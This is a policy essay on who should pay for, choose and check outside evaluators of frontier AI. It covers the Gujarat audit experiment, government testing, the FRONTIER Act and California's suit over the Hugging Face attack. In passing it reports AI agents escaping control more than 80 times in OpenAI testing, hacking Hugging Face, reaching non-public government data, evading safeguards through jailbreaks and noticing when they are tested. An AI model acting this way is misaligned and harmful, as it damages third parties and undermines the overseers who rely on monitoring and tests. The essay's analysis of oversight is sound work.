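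Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

With the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better or more honest auditors.

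The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the worst polluters. A fall of that size would make a plant in the middle of a normal distribution cleaner than about 58% of plants had been before. Duflo and colleagues therefore traced the effect of auditors' incentives through to the harm itself, which nobody has done for AI testing.

### Would the same changes work for AI?

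The experiment is good evidence that an auditor's incentives can matter a great deal, but the same reforms might do less for AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings, but whether a model is likely to deceive its developer is a judgement, and a second team might disagree only because it used different tests. Checkers could still repeat the tests that produce a number, such as how often a set of jailbreaks works.

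Random assignment also requires many evaluators who can do the same job. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. SecureBio's biologists can't replace Apollo's specialists in deception, so for some tests there would be only two or three evaluators to choose from. Evaluators would also expect to work with the same few developers again, which could give them a reason to be lenient even if they were assigned at random.

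In Gujarat, the regulator could punish a plant when an honest audit showed it was polluting too much, so the plant had a reason to clean up. An American AI company that receives a bad report often faces only bad publicity. More honest reports might therefore inform the public without changing the models much.

Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors routinely falsified their measurements, while no comparable evidence exists about AI evaluators, some of whom publish findings that embarrass the companies. If money and access bias AI evaluators, they probably do so less visibly, by leading them to avoid certain questions or soften their wording, which a back-check of the published numbers would miss. Finally, the experiment can't show which reform had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced several together.

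### Accountants and rating agencies

Bond ratings give clearer evidence of the effect of payment. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to about the same level once issuers paid. Moody's serves as a comparison because its payment system stayed the same throughout. The agencies were also private firms judging something uncertain, so they resemble AI evaluators more closely than Gujarat's auditors did.

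The record of financial auditing is more mixed. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case as a warning that financial dependence undermines oversight. But one case can't show how common the problem is. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied many American companies and found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors stayed independent because they risked lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

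AI evaluators have reputations to protect, but so far they have little reason to fear lawsuits over a careless report. They may also be biased without knowing it. In a laboratory experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), people playing auditors valued a company in their client's favour, even when the experimenters paid them to be accurate. Sincerely believing that they are fair therefore does little to protect evaluators from bias, whether it comes from fees or friendships.

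### Who should pay, choose and check?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. At that rate, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together contribute up to about $360 million a year based on their 2026 spending plans, though not all of that spending is for AI.

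Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, set the qualifications for evaluators and approve their methods. Evaluators who work with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. They want the companies' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which is a weakness because companies that pay voluntarily can stop paying after a bad report.

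A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Listed companies in the United States already pay one to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors' work, but the companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would choose the evaluator | Who would check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund, as Koivula and Tlaie propose | AI companies voluntarily, with some help from donors | The fund | The fund, and later an accreditation body |
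| Compulsory levy | AI companies, by law | A public body, if the law gives it that power | The same body or a separate inspector |
| Random assignment, as in Gujarat | A central pool | Chance, from a list of qualified evaluators | Independent staff who repeat a sample of the tests |
| Accreditation or licensing | Often still the developer | Often still the developer | The licensing body, which can withdraw a licence |
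| Cooling-off periods | No change | No change, but fewer people would qualify | No change |

Accreditation has made the most political progress of these ideas. Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organizations", and Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Several bills now use the idea, including the FRONTIER Act, which an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) praises for creating a market for independent verification. A market would bring in people and money, but Gujarat's market for state-certified auditors rewarded those who gave plants favourable reports. Licensing helps only if someone checks the evaluators' work and is prepared to revoke their licences.

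Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier AI and develop standards for them (Fortune, 2026). At the same time, he and more than 30 other researchers published a detailed framework for auditing frontier AI companies. Common standards would make it harder for an evaluator to win business by asking easier questions, but they don't determine who pays for the audits.

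Insurers might be better customers for outside evaluators than developers are, because an insurer that has to pay for an accident wants to know the real risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that undergo credible tests, but they accept that such discounts would first require clear laws on who is liable for harm. Insurers also struggle to price a disaster that could strike everywhere at once.

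Cooling-off periods are meant to stop evaluators from going easy on a company where they hope to work. American law already makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client, or the firm loses the audit. Someone who has left an AI company may also hold shares they can't sell for some time, and a rule against assessing a former employer until the shares are gone would be easy to justify. A long ban on changing jobs would do more harm, because the field is short of people and a researcher who might want to join Anthropic one day could decide never to work for METR.

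Who chooses the evaluator probably deserves more attention than who pays. METR takes no fees, but it still needs each company's consent to see anything that isn't public. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of its assessors' teams. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A pooled fund that paid evaluators but let developers choose them would leave developers with most of that power.

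Anthropic could adopt one part of the Gujarat design, the random rechecks, without a fund or a law. It now has two evaluators with access to its systems, and it pays Accenture but not METR. It could let METR repeat a random sample of Accenture's tests and publish any differences. Accenture would then know that a lenient result might be discovered, and METR already has much of the access it would need.

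## What do governments test, fund and require?

The British and American governments test many of the most advanced AI models, mostly because developers let them. Neither Britain's AISI nor America's CAISI can order a company to hand over a model or fix a fault. The European Union can demand both and fine a company that refuses. American states mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, though Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

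### What the two institutes can do

UK AISI tests whether models can help people make weapons or break into networks, whether models might escape human control, and how well their safeguards resist attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, doesn't regulate companies.

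The institutes can also test a model without an agreement if it is already public. In 2025 CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Testers can evaluate open-weight models and finished products this way, but they can't get access to an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

Governments' access to unreleased models depends on the developer. In April 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos, a then-unreleased Anthropic model that was very good at hacking, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. UK AISI also had access, while central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left out, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

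Developers also decide what to do with the results. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute also jailbroke the model's safeguards but couldn't check OpenAI's final fixes. OpenAI released the model, saying that its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. Transformer argues that government testing is of limited use if the testers can't verify the final product and the company doesn't have to listen to them. That is right about GPT-5.5, but voluntary testing has helped, since both institutes have found flaws that developers then fixed.

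### The June 2026 order and the hold on GPT-5.6

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

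Under the planned framework, a developer could submit a model for evaluation. The director of the NSA would set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. If a model met that threshold, the developer would give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

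The government's 30 days could end while the developer is still changing the safeguards, because trusted partners may receive a model weeks before the public does. Some press accounts call this a 30-day review before release, which could therefore give the wrong impression.

Trump's executive order on preventing AI cyber threats doesn't require a licence or any other permission to release a model. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

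Later that month, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, reportedly made the decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) relays these reports and calls the result a licensing regime.

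The government held back the model without a published standard for doing so. Hashim notes that it had no defined benchmark for when a model is safe to release, and the framework in the June order was voluntary and unfinished. Axios reported that officials wanted the delay partly to finish building their testing system.

OpenAI may have complied because the government had other ways to apply pressure. Earlier in June, the government had blocked Anthropic from deploying Claude Fable over similar worries about hacking, and Anthropic was still negotiating over an export ban on the model. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat the request as mandatory.

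Hashim thinks the government was right to act, even if the process was improvised. The hold gave officials more time and was short, since the public could use GPT-5.6 Sol by mid-July. But a developer can't prepare for a test when nobody has defined what counts as passing, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating rival companies equally. Altman told the government that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

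### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. It lets developers use their own staff and doesn't require outside evaluation, though press accounts differ on this.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

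The EU's AI Office can also test models itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its demands for access with fines, and it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable power.

The table includes bills and voluntary agreements as well as laws in force. It describes the two California bills as their sponsors proposed them in 2025.

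| Measure | What it requires of testing | Who must comply | Start and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
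| EU Code of Practice | Use independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Companies that sign the safety chapter | Published July 2025; no separate fine |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report test results and any use of outside evaluators | Mainly large frontier developers | Since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
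| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits | Frontier developers | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Would let state-approved private bodies certify models | Developers that choose to take part | Certification would be voluntary |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | Would make AI auditors register and follow rules of conduct | Auditors | Registration would start in 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | Developers that choose to take part | Framework due August 1, 2026; no penalty for staying out |
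| White House Accord | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed September 29, 2026; not legally enforceable |

The California and New York laws largely require a company to follow its own plan. This makes it risky to promise thorough tests and then skip them, but the company can write a less demanding plan instead. An auditor can check whether the company followed the plan, which a regulator reading published documents can't easily do.

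The White House Accord promises outside auditing sooner than Illinois requires it. OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators may be an early effect of the accord. But under the accord, a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would face only embarrassment.

### The proposed federal law

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into federal law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Its duties would grow with the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

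| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum, but it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
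| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Current tests can't estimate the chance of such rare events, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

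The bill addresses some conflicts of interest that affect outside evaluators. It bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other. A verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But developers would still choose and hire their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

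The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models become much cheaper to train, a small company might build one without ever needing an audit.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the audit rules.

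This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If officials cited an imminent catastrophe to justify a hold like the one on GPT-5.6, they would have to give written reasons, and a judge could review the decision. The high threshold would also limit when officials could use the power. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control, but it's less clear that it would have justified an emergency order. Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps earlier.

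By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and its sponsors disagreed about its future. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. In November, Trahan released an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

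The trade group CCIA prefers a single national standard. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, of which testing rules are a small part. AVERI, which promotes outside audits, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

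Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both houses in November, but they will have too few seats to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026, without waiting for a federal law. He claims under general state law that OpenAI engaged in unfair or misleading business practices and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community.

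No one disputes that the attack happened. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own report shows that staff let testing continue after early alerts, which helps Bonta's case. No court has ruled on whether the company broke the law.

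Bonta also refers to "80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

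OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Even if those incidents show that agents are hard to contain, OpenAI may still have taken too little care.

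The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he is asking for a court order requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could affect testing far more than the penalties would.

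The case could also discourage companies from looking for problems or reporting them, since the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself. A law could reduce this risk by protecting prompt, honest reports while punishing concealment and repeated carelessness.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory testing is that evaluators currently have to accept whatever access a company offers. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to give its verifier unredacted records at any time. The verifier could start work long before a launch and would still have a legal right to the records if the company became less cooperative.

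A legal duty would also cover companies that wouldn't volunteer. A developer that tests carefully now bears costs that a careless rival can avoid. Anthropic made a similar argument for abandoning its promise to pause unilaterally. A yearly requirement would also give evaluators steadier work, so they could hire and train people without depending on the next grant.

Opponents can reasonably object that the methods aren't ready. Attack success rates often can't be compared, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A law that fixed today's benchmarks in place could force companies to spend years on tests that no longer reveal much. Fathom proposes licensing competing verifiers, who can improve their methods, and revoking the licences of those whose work fails in practice. This would avoid freezing the methods, but competition rewards good work only if someone can recognise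 it, and a verifier's carelessness might be discovered only after a catastrophe.

Auditors could still check many things without a mature science of evaluation, such as whether monitors were running, how quickly staff responded to alerts, and whether a published score matched the company's records. An auditor reading OpenAI's alerts in June 2026 might have asked why staff had let a hacking test continue. These checks are the strongest reason to start audits now, but judgements about catastrophic risk need more caution.

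Compulsory audits could become a formality, especially if auditors only check whether a company followed its own undemanding plan. Setting minimum standards and letting auditors choose what to inspect without warning would help but not fully solve the problem, because companies learn what auditors usually look for.

Large companies could also use the rules to protect themselves. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they have the experts officials will consult. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews. That support could be sincere, self-interested or both. The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act largely spare small companies from audits, but they don't stop large ones from influencing the standards or hiring the people who enforce them. The bill would require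 an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent, which could expose such influence but wouldn't prevent it.

The shortage of qualified auditors is the most immediate problem. If the law required hundreds of audits tomorrow, inexperienced firms would do many of them. Illinois allows time to prepare by starting in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised work. The Act's strictest duties would apply only to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, probably no more than a dozen or so. The shortage is therefore a good reason to start with the largest developers, but not to exempt them. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is riskier, because it removes the outside check when evaluators are scarcest.

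### Has a legal requirement changed a deployed model?

Nobody has yet shown that a legal requirement to test made a deployed model safer. The best-documented fixes, such as those to ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters, came from testing that the companies agreed to. The hold on GPT-5.6 changed who could use the model and when, but no testing law required it. There is also no public evidence that the hold improved the model's safeguards.

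It is too early to tell whether such laws work. The EU gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and the main requirements of New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks and test results, so it is hard to tell how much the law has changed what they do.

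Other kinds of law have already changed AI products. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. These changes affected the service more than the underlying model, and they didn't result from a safety test. But the regulator had named specific faults, and OpenAI had to address them before it could return to the Italian market. A regulator that relied on safety tests would need equally specific findings, and the power to keep a product off the market until the developer fixed the faults.
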